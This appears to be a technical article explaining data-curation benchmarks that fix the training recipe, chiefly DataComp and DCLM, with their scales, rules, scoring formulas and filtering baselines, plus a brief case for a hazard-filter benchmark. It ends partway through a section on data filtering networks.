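# Benchmarks that fix the training recipe and vary the data: DataComp, DCLM and the case for a hazard-filter benchmark

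## What a data benchmark with a fixed training recipe is

A data benchmark with a fixed training recipe is a contest between training sets for machine-learning models. Every entrant trains the same model with the same code for the same number of steps, and may change only the data. The dataset whose model scores best on a common set of tests wins. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) set up such a contest for pairs of images and captions from the web. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), known as DCLM, did the same for text.

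DataComp and DCLM both concern pretraining, the long first stage of making a model. Pretraining starts with random parameters and adjusts them using an enormous, general collection of text or images. Most of that collection usually comes from a web crawl, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves a copy of each page it reaches. Both benchmarks draw on the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that makes its crawls freely available. A raw crawl contains a lot of spam, boilerplate and repetition, so developers use data filters, which are rules or small classifiers that keep some documents and discard the rest. A benchmark is a task with public rules and a common scoring method, so that groups working separately can compare results.

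### Turning the usual benchmark around

For most of the field's history, researchers compared models trained on the same data. In the best-known case, ImageNet, everybody trained on the same 1.2 million labelled photographs and tried to get better results by improving the architecture or the training method. This worked very well for improving architectures and training methods, but it taught people much less about data. Gadre and colleagues contrast the thousands of published experiments on model design with how little anyone knew about why one image-text dataset worked better than another. Their benchmark, DataComp, keeps the model and training recipe fixed and compares datasets instead.

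These benchmarks fix the training recipe because differences in recipe confound comparisons between datasets. Write S(D, R) for the test score of a model trained on dataset D with recipe R, where R covers the architecture, the code, the amount of compute and the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which governs how far the parameters move at each step). Suppose one team publishes S(A, R₁), another publishes S(B, R₂), and the first score is higher. Dataset A may be better than dataset B, or the first team may have had a better architecture or more compute. Nobody can tell which from the two scores alone, and Li and colleagues argue that much of the literature on data curation had this problem.

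Gadre and colleagues list figures that show how badly dataset comparisons can mislead when the training recipes differ. OpenAI trained its original image-text model, CLIP, on a private set of 400 million image-text pairs, and it reached 75.5% accuracy on ImageNet. With the same architecture and compute, a model trained on LAION-2B, a public set of 2.3 billion pairs, reached 73.1%. A larger model trained on LAION-2B with about six times as much compute reached 78.0%, which reverses the order of the two datasets.

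When R is the same for both datasets, the difference S(A, R) − S(B, R) comes from the data, apart from random variation between training runs. That difference may change under another recipe. For example, dataset A could beat dataset B with a small model and lose to it with a large one.

Secrecy about training data made the problem worse. Li and colleagues note that the developers of Llama, Mistral and Gemma published the models' parameters but not their training sets, and described the data only in outline. An outsider who suspected a confound could not rerun the comparison. A public pool of raw data and a public recipe at least give outsiders a comparison they can rerun.

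### The four steps of an entry

DataComp and DCLM have the same workflow. Imagine a university group with a new classifier for spotting informative web pages.

The group first chooses a compute scale, a preset combination of model size, training budget and amount of raw data. The benchmarks offer several scales because training is expensive. A run at DataComp's smallest scale took four hours on one graphics processor, and a run at the largest took 81 hours on 512 of them.

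The group then builds its dataset, which is its entry. In the filtering track, it may use only data from the organisers' candidate pool, so it runs its classifier over the pool and decides how strictly to filter. In the open-data track, it may add material from elsewhere. The final dataset can be any size. The recipe fixes the total amount of data the model sees, so training repeats a small dataset more times than a large one.

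Then the group trains a model from scratch on its dataset, using the supplied code and the hyperparameters for its scale. It can't tune anything at this step, even if it suspects its data would do better with a different learning rate. This is a drawback of the design, and a group with unusual data could reasonably object to it.

Finally, the group runs the supplied tests, 38 in DataComp and 53 in DCLM, and the results become the dataset's score. The model serves to measure the dataset and doesn't have to be useful for anything else.

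### The two kinds of model

DataComp's instrument is a CLIP model, which consists of two encoders. One turns an image into a list of numbers, a vector, and the other turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. Training pushes the vectors of an image and its own caption together and pushes mismatched ones apart. In a batch of N pairs, let s(i, j) be the similarity between image i and caption j. For each image, training lowers the quantity

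−log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over all N captions in the batch and τ is a scaling factor. A matching term does the same for each caption against all the images. The quantity is small when an image sits much closer to its own caption than to anyone else's.

A model of this kind can sort pictures into categories without having trained on labels for them. The tester writes a short caption for each candidate class, such as "a photo of a hawk", and picks the class whose caption the model places closest to the picture. This is zero-shot classification, and DataComp relies on it throughout. Filtering matters because this method depends on how well the model has learned to match pictures with captions. Captions in the pool come from alt-text, the description that a web author attaches to an image, and if the alt-text is a file name or an advertising slogan, training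 still teaches the model to match the picture with it.

DCLM evaluates a dataset by training a decoder-only language model on it, the same kind of model as GPT-2 and Llama. The model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token using only the tokens before it. Training lowers −log p(actual next token), averaged over the text. The model picks up facts and reasoning to the extent that they help it predict the next token, so what it knows depends heavily on what it read. DCLM tests the model straight after pretraining, without any further training on the tasks. For some tests, the prompt contains a few solved examples. "MMLU 5-shot" scores, which are common in this literature, come from prompts with five solved examples followed by a multiple-choice exam question.

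### Earlier and neighbouring contests

The idea of fixing the model is older than DataComp, but the early contests were tiny. *DataPerf* (Mazumder, Banbury and colleagues, 2022) describes one on recognising Roman numerals. The organisers fixed the architecture, limited the size of the dataset and let entrants improve the training images however they liked. Across some 2,500 submissions, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, compared with 90.2% for humans. Selecting images automatically and adding altered copies worked better than finding wrong labels, which the organisers had expected to win. The task was a toy problem, but a gain of 21 points without changing the model was a good argument for taking data seriously.

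DataPerf is a suite of five such challenges, and its data-selection challenges freeze the model and its hyperparameters. In the smallest, entrants pick at most 25 or at most 60 audio clips per language from a large, noisy collection of spoken words, and the organisers train a fixed set of simple classifiers on them to recognise five target words. The choice of clips affects the result even at this size. With 25 English clips, one baseline selection method scored 0.32 and another 0.49, where 1 is perfect. But the classifiers use a feature extractor already trained on other data, so the clips affect only the last layer of the system. In DataComp and DCLM, the whole model is trained on the entry. Mazumder and colleagues also planned a division in which entrants would submit a selection algorithm to be tested on a training set they had not seen.

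In *Data-Juicer*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) present a toolkit from Alibaba for cleaning and mixing text. To test it, they trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on up to 150 billion tokens, changing only the data. Their refined mixture of two public corpora, RedPajama and the Pile, beat the unrefined versions at every checkpoint. They also compared their model with two that other teams had trained on at least twice as many tokens. Theirs scored 34.21, against 33.97 and 33.96. This second comparison deserves much less weight because the recipes differ and the margin is only a quarter of a point.

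The toolkit's developers then ran contests of their own, and ModelScope's *Data-Juicer* project page lists four that opened between October 2023 and July 2024. One of them, BetterMixture, concerned fine-tuning, a short further round of training after pretraining. Zhao and Fang, who took third place, report in *Technical Report* (2024) that entrants had to train a fixed 7-billion-parameter model on at most 10 million tokens from 20 supplied datasets, with no outside data. The organisers set most of the hyperparameters, but Zhao and Fang chose the learning rate. Raising it tenfold moved their score from 1.443 to 1.455, the same gain they had just got from reordering their training samples. They report no repeated runs, so both gains could be noise. If the gains are real, changing one open setting improved the score as much as a step of data work did, and a leaderboard would have shown both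 as improvements in the data.

BabyLM, a yearly challenge that began in 2023, is often listed with DataComp, but its organisers cap the data and leave the model free. They chose the cap because children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first round, in which two tracks required a supplied corpus of 100 million or 10 million words and a third, called Loose, allowed other text within the 100-million-word limit. The winning entry used a better architecture, while the many entrants who tried curriculum learning (ordering the data deliberately, usually from easy to hard) mostly gained little from it. Li and colleagues count only the Loose track among the forerunners of DCLM, though its entrants could change the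 model as well as the data.

BabyLM's rules have since moved somewhat closer to DataComp's. By the third round, entrants could build their own corpus in every track, but their models could see at most 1 billion words in total, including repeats, or 100 million in the smallest track (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). The organisers added this limit because extra passes over the data had raised scores the year before, which favoured groups with more hardware. New architectures and training objectives still did best.

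*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 round, which keeps the 100-million-word and 10-million-word tracks and adds a multilingual one. Entrants to the new track mix English, Dutch and Chinese in any proportion up to 100 million words, adjusted for how many bytes each language needs to express the same content. Choosing the mixture is a data-curation problem, but entrants also choose the architecture, so readers will not be able to tell from a winning entry alone whether the mixture or the model was responsible.

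The 2026 organisers also replaced their corpus with a detoxified version after researchers found that models trained on the old one could produce hate speech. The contest does not score how well the cleaning worked or how it affected the models' other abilities.

### Filters that remove hazards

A hazard filter removes training data expected to give a model dangerous capabilities, such as detailed knowledge of how to make a pathogen spread more easily. The filters tested in DataComp and DCLM are quality filters, which are judged by how much they improve the model. A hazard filter has to be judged both by how much dangerous knowledge it keeps out of the model and by how much other knowledge the model loses. Deleting every page about biology would keep out the dangerous knowledge but make the model useless for medicine. Differences in training recipe are also a more serious confound for hazard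 filters, because a model that is small or badly trained knows little about pathogens too. If two teams test their filters with different recipes, the one with the weaker model may appear to have the better filter. Fixing the recipe would remove that ambiguity, which is the main reason to think the design could work for hazard filters. The scoring would have to change, however, since DataComp and DCLM score only what a model can do. Gadre and colleagues did screen sexually explicit and threatening material out of the DataComp pool, but they did so before the contest opened, so entrants did not compete on that screening.

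## What is frozen and what may vary: pools, budgets, tracks and scores

Entrants in DataComp and DCLM choose a compute scale, which fixes the model, the hyperparameters, the training budget and, in the filtering track, the candidate pool.

### The scales

DataComp has four scales. At each scale, the number of image-text pairs in the pool equals the number the model sees in training, counting repeats, so a single column gives both.

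| Scale | Image encoder | Pairs in the pool, and pairs seen | Compute (MACs) | Batch size | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | ViT-B/32 | 12.8 million | 9.5 × 10¹⁶ | 4,096 | 0.0005 |
| medium | ViT-B/32 | 128 million | 9.5 × 10¹⁷ | 4,096 | 0.0005 |
| large | ViT-B/16 | 1.28 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 8,192 | 0.0005 |
| xlarge | ViT-L/14 | 12.8 billion | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 90,112 | 0.001 |

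A multiply-accumulate operation (MAC) is one multiplication and one addition. The computing time for a run rises from 4 hours on an A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, to about 41,500 hours at xlarge, or almost five years on a single chip.

The image encoder is a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts a picture into square patches and processes them as a sequence. In ViT-B/32, B stands for the base size and 32 is the width of a patch in pixels. The training images are 224 pixels wide and high, so ViT-B/32 processes 49 patches per picture and ViT-B/16 processes 196. ViT-L/14 processes 256 and also has many more parameters. Compute rises 27-fold from medium to large and 42-fold from large to xlarge, while the number of pairs rises only tenfold each time, because the encoder changes at both steps. The encoder stays the same from small to medium. If a filter does well at medium scale and badly at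 large, the new encoder, the longer training or the bigger pool could be responsible.

DCLM has five scales, with names such as 7B-2x. The first part gives the approximate number of parameters and the second part is a multiplier for the training budget:

training tokens = 20 × parameters × multiplier

Twenty tokens per parameter is roughly the ratio that DeepMind's researchers found most efficient for a given amount of compute in their 2022 work on the Chinchilla model. Developers often train for longer than that, because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run than a large one. Li and colleagues then estimate the compute in FLOPs, which are single additions or multiplications:

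compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations.

| Scale | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOPs) | H100 hours | Tokens in the pool |
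|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M-1x | 412 million | 8.2 billion | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 26 | 469 billion |
| 1B-1x | 1.44 billion | 28.8 billion | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 240 | 1.64 trillion |
| 1B-5x | 1.44 billion | 144 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 1,200 | 8.2 trillion |
| 7B-1x | 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 3,700 | 7.85 trillion |
| 7B-2x | 6.9 billion | 276 billion | 1.1 × 10²² | 7,300 | 15.7 trillion |

For the last row, 20 × 6.9 billion × 2 gives 276 billion tokens, and 6 × 6.9 billion × 276 billion gives about 1.1 × 10²² FLOPs. The run takes 7,300 hours, or about ten months, on one H100, the A100's successor. The smallest run takes just over a day on one chip, which a university group can easily afford.

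DCLM's two 1B scales use the same model, as do its two 7B scales. DCLM can therefore test whether a filter remains effective under longer training without also changing the model.

### Why entrants choose the size of the dataset

Gadre and colleagues rejected the idea of comparing only datasets of equal size, though it may seem fairer, because developers are actually limited by the amount of raw data and compute they have. How much of the raw data to keep is one of the main decisions in building a training set, and entrants couldn't make it if every dataset had to contain, for example, a billion pairs.

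The organisers have to fix the pool, because a larger pool lets a team be more selective. If two teams each want 100 million pairs, the one with a pool of one billion has to keep the best 10%, while the one with ten billion can keep the best 1%. The second team will probably end up with the better dataset even if both use the same filter. The organisers also have to fix the training budget. If every model made one pass through its dataset, a larger dataset would also bring more training, and nobody could separate the two effects.

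The number of passes over a dataset is the fixed training budget divided by the dataset's size. DataComp's budget equals its pool, so an entrant who keeps a fraction f of the pool gets 1/f passes. At the xlarge scale, the best training set that Gadre and colleagues built, DataComp-1B, keeps 1.4 billion of 12.8 billion pairs, so the model sees each one about nine times.

A model learns less from repeated pairs than from the same number of new ones. DataComp reports two runs that happen to isolate this effect. One trained on the whole small pool for ten times the usual number of steps, so the model saw 12.8 million pairs ten times each. The other was the ordinary run on the unfiltered medium pool, where the model saw 128 million pairs once each. The encoder, batch size and learning rate were the same. The first model averaged 0.196 over the 38 tests and the second averaged 0.258. The small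 pool is a random subset of the medium one, so nearly all of that gap must come from repetition. Cutting the small pool in half at random, which meant twenty passes, lowered the score to 0.150, and cutting it to a quarter lowered it to 0.119.

So a strict filter in DataComp has to select data good enough to make up for the repeated examples. If a filter discards nine tenths of the pool and only matches the score from training on the whole pool, the data it kept is much better than the pool's average.

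DCLM's entrants mostly avoid this trade-off. At every scale, the pool holds about 57 tokens for each token of training, so an entrant who keeps a fraction f of the pool trains for 1/(57f) passes over the kept data. A filter can discard 98% of the pool and still supply enough text for the whole run without repetition. At 7B-2x, keeping 1% of the pool leaves 157 billion tokens, each used a little under twice on average, while keeping 10% leaves 1.57 trillion, of which the run uses less than a fifth.

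It would therefore be a mistake to apply one benchmark's finding about how strictly to filter to the other. DCLM's ratio of 57 raw tokens to each training token also suits developers with plenty of raw text. At that ratio, all 240 trillion tokens of DCLM-Pool would support a training run of about 4.2 trillion tokens. A developer who wanted to train for longer on the same crawl would have to filter more loosely than DCLM's entrants do, or repeat more of the data.

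Li and colleagues shrink the pool at smaller scales by drawing a random sample of documents, partly because few groups can download and store the whole thing. They also want to encourage filters that still work at larger scales. If entrants had the full pool at every scale, the small-scale contest would reward filters too strict to use on bigger models. An entrant at 400M-1x could keep one token in 29,000 and still have the 8.2 billion needed. At 7B-2x, the same filter would supply the same 8.2 billion tokens for a run of 276 billion, so the model would have to train on each token more than thirty times.

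### The rules of the two tracks

An entry in DataComp's filtering track is a list of identifiers for pairs in CommonPool. The same identifier may appear more than once, so entrants can give good pairs extra weight as well as drop bad ones.

Both benchmarks let entrants filter with models trained on outside data. DataComp even supplies scores from two such models with CommonPool. These are OpenAI's CLIP models, which were trained on private data and rate how well each image matches its caption. Outside data therefore influences the filtering track by affecting which examples the filters keep. Banning such models would rule out most learned filters and make the contest much less useful. But a winning entry may owe part of its success to a good model that someone else trained on data outsiders can't inspect.

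Rewriting is harder to regulate. An entrant could ask a language model to paraphrase a thin page about photosynthesis and get back most of a textbook chapter that the model had learned elsewhere. DCLM's rules forbid adding outside data this way, but they leave some room for dispute because any rewrite draws on what the rewriting model learned in training.

The rules on test data differ more. DCLM lets entrants use it only for evaluation and decontamination. DataComp bars any use of the test images but lets entrants use the names of the test classes and the training images from the same tasks. For example, Gadre and colleagues allow a filter that looks for the ImageNet class "triceratops".

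That rule is generous because ImageNet and six datasets designed to test models trained on it make up seven of DataComp's 38 tests, so a filter that selects images of ImageNet's subjects starts with an advantage. Such a filter may also produce a good general dataset, but its score overstates the dataset's value to users interested in other subjects.

DataComp's organisers also removed near-copies of test images from the pool before the contest. Their detector flagged about 3% of the images they had downloaded. At the same setting, it found 80% of the true copies on a separate benchmark for spotting altered copies, so some near-copies probably remain in the pool. Li and colleagues did not clean DCLM-Pool this way, but they give entrants tools to decontaminate it themselves.

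The open-data track drops the limit on the pool. In DataComp's version, entrants may use existing datasets or assemble their own, provided that they exclude test images. They may also draw on a CommonPool of any size, so a group at the small scale can pick its data from all 12.8 billion pairs. The organisers may run their own safety checks on outside data and disqualify entries that fail. DCLM's mixing track similarly lets entrants combine the pool with other sources. The training budget still applies in both tracks, so they show how good a dataset can be for a given amount of training. They are less informative about filters, because a winner may have succeeded by finding a better source.

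In both tracks, DataComp forbids changes to any detail of training, including the optimiser. DCLM also forbids changes to the evaluation code.

### The frozen recipes

DataComp trains its models with OpenCLIP, an open-source reproduction of OpenAI's CLIP. At the three smaller scales, the hyperparameters match OpenAI's, except that the batches are smaller to fit the runs on reasonable hardware. At xlarge, the largest scale, DataComp uses a larger batch than OpenAI did, to keep many chips busy at once, and doubles the learning rate.

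Batch size matters a lot for CLIP because it sets how many wrong captions each image is compared with. That number is 4,095 at the small scale and 90,111 at xlarge. Larger batches also mean fewer updates for the same amount of data. The xlarge model sees ten times as many pairs as the large one but takes fewer steps, about 142,000 compared with about 156,000.

DCLM trains its language models with OpenLM, an open-source library. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, comes from GPT-NeoX, an earlier open model. The learning rate peaks at 0.003 for the 400M and 1B models and at 0.002 for the 7B model. The context length, the most text the model can process at once, is 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words, which is very short by current standards. A book has to be split into pieces, so an entrant who collects long documents can expect little benefit from their length.

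A frozen recipe can produce a much worse model from a curated dataset than from the unfiltered pool. Gadre and colleagues tried to balance the medium pool so that about 1,200 kinds of object would appear equally often. Some objects appeared in few pairs, so the balanced dataset contained many copies of those pairs. Training went badly wrong, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 17.6% on the unfiltered pool to 3.8%.

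They suspect that copies of the same image-caption pair often ended up in the same batch. Training would then have treated an image's own caption as a wrong answer and pushed the two apart. If so, a recipe that kept duplicates out of the same batch might have raised the score. Entrants cannot make that change, so the low score shows only that this balanced dataset works badly with this recipe, not that balancing is a bad idea.

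### How the scores work

DataComp's main score is the unweighted average of the results on its 38 tests. Most of the results are accuracies, but a few tests use other measures. GeoDE, which contains photographs of objects from around the world, counts only the accuracy in the region where the model does worst. The two main retrieval tests average how often the model finds the right caption for an image and how often it finds the right image for a caption.

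The organisers chose zero-shot testing over training a final layer on each task before measuring accuracy, partly because zero-shot testing takes less compute. On ImageNet, the two methods ranked the models in nearly the same order. The rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.99 in the filtering track and 1.0 in the open-data track. They also kept three test sets secret for a year to catch entrants who had tuned their data too closely to the public tests.

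DataComp doesn't correct scores for guessing. Three of the 38 tests have only two possible answers, so a model that guesses gets about half of their questions right, which adds about 0.04 to its average. The small-scale model trained on unfiltered data averages only 0.132. A score of 0.26 is therefore more than twice as far above guessing as a score of 0.13. On five tests, which involve counting objects, judging distances and spotting tumours in tissue, every model scored close to random. Gadre and colleagues tried leaving those five out, found no substantial difference in their results, and kept the full set.

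DCLM reports three scores. The first is plain accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing gives 25%. Small models hardly do better than that, so MMLU scores are no use for comparing datasets at the smaller scales. Li and colleagues therefore use CORE as their main score. It averages 22 tests that give a fairly steady signal even for small models, such as HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, and ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The third score, EXTENDED, averages all 53 tests, including the 22 in CORE. Because of this overlap, agreement between the two scores is weaker confirmation than it looks.

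CORE and EXTENDED both use centred accuracy. If a is a model's accuracy on a test and r is the accuracy of random guessing, then

centred accuracy = (a − r) / (1 − r)

A model that gets 40% on a test with four options has a centred score of (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20. A model that gets 60% on a test with two options has the same centred score, (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20. Both are a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score. If the model must write an answer instead of choosing one, r, the accuracy expected from guessing, is zero and centring changes nothing. A model that does worse than guessing gets a negative score.

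The formula needs the correct guessing rate, r, for each test, and for more than a year DCLM's code had the wrong rate for some multiple-choice tests. In September 2025, the developers announced in the project's code repository, mlfoundations' *DataComp-LM (DCLM)*, that they had corrected these rates. CORE and EXTENDED scores from before the correction are not directly comparable with later ones, but the developers expect the datasets to rank in the same order.

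They are probably right, but the formula does not guarantee it. A change in r shifts every model's score on a test, and it also changes how much that test counts in the average, because each extra point of accuracy adds 1/(1 − r) points of centred accuracy. If a correction moves r on one test from 0.25 to 0.50, each extra point of accuracy on that test adds 2 centred points instead of 1.33. A dataset that leads another by three points of accuracy on that test then gains about 0.001 in CORE score relative to the other, since the test is one of 22. Two datasets that close together could swap places, and corrections to several tests could add up to more. Larger gaps should survive, but anyone comparing an old CORE score with a new one needs to recompute the old one first.

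## Building an image-text training set in DataComp

### From Common Crawl to CommonPool

To build CommonPool, Gadre and colleagues went through Common Crawl's metadata files from 2014 to November 2022 and collected the web address of every image that had alt-text. After removing repeats, they had about 88 billion pairs of address and alt-text. They compared addresses and alt-text but not the images, so the same photograph could remain under several addresses. They shuffled the list, tried to download about 40 billion of the images, and got 16.8 billion. Some downloads failed because links were dead or servers limited automated downloads.

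Screening for explicit pictures and offensive captions removed about 19% of the downloads and left 13.6 billion pairs. Removing near-copies of test images cut the total to 13.1 billion, and the organisers drew 12.8 billion of those at random to make the xlarge pool. Each smaller pool is a random subset of the next larger one.

The organisers publish image addresses and captions, and entrants download the images themselves. Each address comes with a hash, a short code computed from the original image file, so entrants can tell if someone has since replaced the image. Some images are no longer available. Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026), in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, could download only 11.49 million of the 12.8 million images in the small pool. The benchmark depends on everyone choosing from the same pool, but an entrant in 2026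 has about a tenth less to choose from than the organisers did. This could affect the results because links probably don't fail at random, whereas losing a random tenth would hardly matter.

CommonPool is about as good a source as the older LAION-2B dataset. Gadre and colleagues filtered CommonPool with LAION-2B's rule, took 130 million pairs from the result and 130 million from LAION-2B, and trained a large-scale model on each set. The CommonPool model reached 55.3% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 0.501 over the 38 tests, while the LAION-2B model reached 55.7% and averaged 0.489. The improvements over LAION-2B described below therefore come mostly from better filters.

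### The baseline filters

The simplest baseline applies a few rules to each pair. The caption must be in English, according to an automatic language detector, and must not be extremely short. The image's shorter side must be more than 200 pixels, and its longer side must be less than three times that length. These rules discard more than three quarters of the pool. The language rule alone discards half and produces most of the gain, which makes sense because the tests use English captions.

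A second baseline filters pairs by the words in their captions. It looks up each word of an English caption in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and takes the word's most likely meaning. It keeps the pair if any of these meanings is a category in ImageNet-21K, the larger version of ImageNet with 14 million images. The filter uses only the caption, so it keeps a pair whose caption mentions a hawk even if the picture shows a baseball cap.

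The image-based baseline looks at the picture instead:

1. Discard pairs with very short or non-English captions.
2. Use OpenAI's CLIP model to turn each remaining image into a vector.
3. Sort the vectors into 100,000 clusters of similar images.
4. For each of ImageNet's 1.2 million training images, find the cluster whose centre is nearest.
5. Keep every image in any cluster that came up in step 4, and discard the other clusters.

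The resulting web images resemble ImageNet's subjects. Their captions may still be poor, since no step after the first checks them.

The fourth baseline measures how well the caption fits the picture. The CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between the vectors that OpenAI's CLIP produces for the image, u, and the caption, v:

CLIP score = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The filter ranks all pairs by this score and keeps the top 30%. With OpenAI's ViT-L/14 model, the cutoff is a score of 0.243. The filter removes pairs such as a photograph of a bicycle with the caption "IMG_2187.jpg".

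DataComp-1B contains the pairs that pass both the image-based filter and the CLIP-score filter. The table shows ImageNet accuracy at the medium and xlarge scales and the average over all 38 tests at xlarge.

| Filter | Share of pool kept | ImageNet, medium | ImageNet, xlarge | Average, xlarge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 17.6% | 72.3% | 0.621 |
| Basic rules | 23% | 22.6% | – | – |
| Caption keywords | 25% | 25.5% | – | – |
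| Image clusters | 23% | 26.8% | – | – |
| CLIP score | 30% | 27.3% | 76.4% | 0.650 |
| Image clusters and CLIP score | 11% | 29.7% | 79.2% | 0.663 |

Pairs that pass both filters make up 11% of the pool. If the filters were unrelated, the share would be about 7% (30% of 23%). One likely reason for the larger overlap is that pairs with high CLIP scores tend to have English captions, which the image-based filter also requires.

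OpenAI's own model, with the same architecture and compute, reached 75.5% on ImageNet and averaged 0.617. The model trained on DataComp-1B scores 3.7 points higher on ImageNet, even though OpenAI's CLIP was used to help choose its training data. A model trained on the unfiltered pool also slightly exceeds OpenAI's average. DataComp-1B is more than three times the size of OpenAI's dataset, so Gadre and colleagues also used a similar combination of filters to select 400 million pairs, the same number as in OpenAI's dataset. The model trained on those pairs reached 76.3% on ImageNet and averaged 0.638, so the advantage does not depend on having more pairs.

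The clustering step selects images that look like ImageNet's, and it helps much more on ImageNet and related tests than on others. Adding it to the CLIP score raises ImageNet accuracy by 2.8 points at xlarge, and accuracy on the six related test sets by 2.4 points on average. The mean over all 38 tests rises by 1.3 points, so the average gain on the other 31 is about one point. The step does not help everywhere. LAION-2B's rule, applied to the same pool, scored higher on the retrieval tests (0.620 against 0.608).

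In the open-data track, Gadre and colleagues started with the pairs with the highest CLIP scores and added 109 million pairs from four outside collections, including stock photographs and Reddit posts. With each outside pair repeated six times, ImageNet accuracy at xlarge rose from 76.4% to 77.6%, but the average stayed about the same and retrieval got worse. A stricter filter on CommonPool helped more than these extra sources.

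### How strictly to filter

Gadre and colleagues kept different fractions of the medium pool, choosing pairs either by highest CLIP score or at random. The table shows ImageNet accuracy for both methods.

| Share of pool kept | Passes over the data | Highest CLIP scores | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| 75% | 1.3 | 21.2% | 17.5% |
| 50% | 2 | 25.4% | 17.1% |
| 30% | 3.3 | 27.3% | – |
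| 25% | 4 | – | 15.5% |
| 20% | 5 | 26.0% | – |
| 10% | 10 | 19.8% | 10.7% |
| 1% | 100 | 1.4% | 0.9% |

A random subset has the same average quality as the whole pool, so no gain in quality offsets the harm from repeating pairs. Halving the pool at random loses only half a point, while keeping the better half by CLIP score gains almost eight. With a tenth of the pool, the random subset loses nearly seven points. The top tenth by CLIP score beats the random tenth by nine points, but most of that advantage only makes up for the repetition. With 1% of the pool, the model sees 1.3 million pairs a hundred times each and learns very little, however good the pairs are.

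Repetition does less harm when the subset is large in absolute terms. A random tenth of the large pool is 128 million pairs, and training on it instead of the whole pool lowers ImageNet accuracy by only 3.3 points. The average over the 38 tests is slightly higher, at 0.442 against 0.437, but the difference is probably noise.

A strict cut also narrows the range of the training data. A filter that relies on an older model tends to discard things that model never learned. Nicolicioiu and colleagues point out that OpenAI's CLIP is bad at retrieving images of subjects that became common after its training, such as Covid-19 and the game Wordle. It may therefore give low scores to good captions on those subjects.

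A toy calculation shows why the best cut depends on the training budget. Suppose a pair is worth q the first time the model sees it, and each further pass is worth only a fraction δ of the pass before. Training for k passes on n pairs is then worth

n × q × (1 + δ + δ² + … + δᵏ⁻¹) = n × q × (1 − δᵏ) / (1 − δ)

Suppose a pool has 100 pairs worth 1 each on average, a strict filter keeps 10 pairs worth 3 each, and δ = 0.8. If the model sees 100 examples, one pass over the whole pool is worth 100 and ten passes over the filtered set are worth about 134, so filtering is better. If the model sees 1,000 examples, ten passes over the whole pool are worth about 446 and a hundred passes over the filtered set are worth about 150, so using the whole pool is better. The filtered set can't be worth more than 150, however long training continues.

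DataComp's own results follow this pattern. Gadre and colleagues trained some of their medium-scale baselines for ten times the usual number of steps. With normal training, the filter behind DataComp-1B scored 29.7% on ImageNet, while a plain cut that kept the top 30% of pairs by CLIP score, using OpenAI's smaller ViT-B/32 model, scored 28.5%. With ten times the training, DataComp-1B's filter reached 40.5% and the plain cut reached 43.6%. DataComp-1B's filter had kept only 14 million pairs, so the model saw each of them about 90 times. The unfiltered pool rose from 17.6% to 37.0%, closing most of its gap with DataComp-1B's filter. The share of pairs to keep for the best average over the 38 tests rose from 30% to 40%.

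At the small scale, longer training reversed the result. Training on the top 30% by CLIP score (ViT-L/14) had given 5.1%, against 2.5% for the unfiltered pool, but after ten times as many steps it gave 8.8%, against 10.2% for the unfiltered pool. Nicolicioiu and colleagues found the same reversal with three training runs per setting. The filtered data averaged 0.158 and the unfiltered data 0.135 at the standard budget, but at eight times that budget the averages were 0.173 and 0.190.

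A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from quantities such as its size or the amount of training. Goyal and colleagues (2024), cited by Nicolicioiu and colleagues, propose scaling laws for CLIP that also account for data quality. They conclude in their title that "data curation cannot be compute agnostic". DataComp-1B is a good set for a model that sees 12.8 billion examples, or about nine passes through the data. A developer who plans to train for much longer should probably filter less strictly, but the xlarge leaderboard would not show this because every entry has the same training budget.

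### Training a model to do the filtering

The baselines use OpenAI's CLIP unmodified. In *Data Filtering Networks*, Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023) trained a CLIP model specifically to score pairs, which they called a data filtering network, or DFN. Among the models they tried, ImageNet accuracy did not predict the quality of the training set a model selected. One model filtered as well as OpenAI's despite having 30% lower ImageNet accuracy.

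The quality of the filter's training data mattered much more. Fang and colleagues started with 10 million pairs from Conceptual 12M, a relatively clean public dataset, and replaced a growing share of them with raw web data. The resulting models' ImageNet accuracy fell gradually, but their usefulness as filters dropped sharply with even a small share of raw data, and the sets they selected were only slightly better than unfiltered data. A plausible explanation is that a model trained on mismatched captions learns to accept them.

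They also tried classifiers that learned to tell Conceptual 12M's images from ordinary web images. At medium scale, filtering with the better classifier led to an average score of 0.276. Filtering by how well the caption fits the image, using a CLIP model trained on the same clean data, worked better and led to an average of 0.335.

The best DFN was a small ViT-B/32 model. Fang and colleagues started from OpenAI's parameters and trained it on 357 million pairs with human-verified captions from a private dataset. They then fine-tuned it on the training sets of ImageNet and of two collections of captioned photographs, MS COCO and Flickr30k. The top 15% of CommonPool by this model's scores forms the dataset DFN-2B. The table compares the DFN with the filter used to build DataComp-1B.

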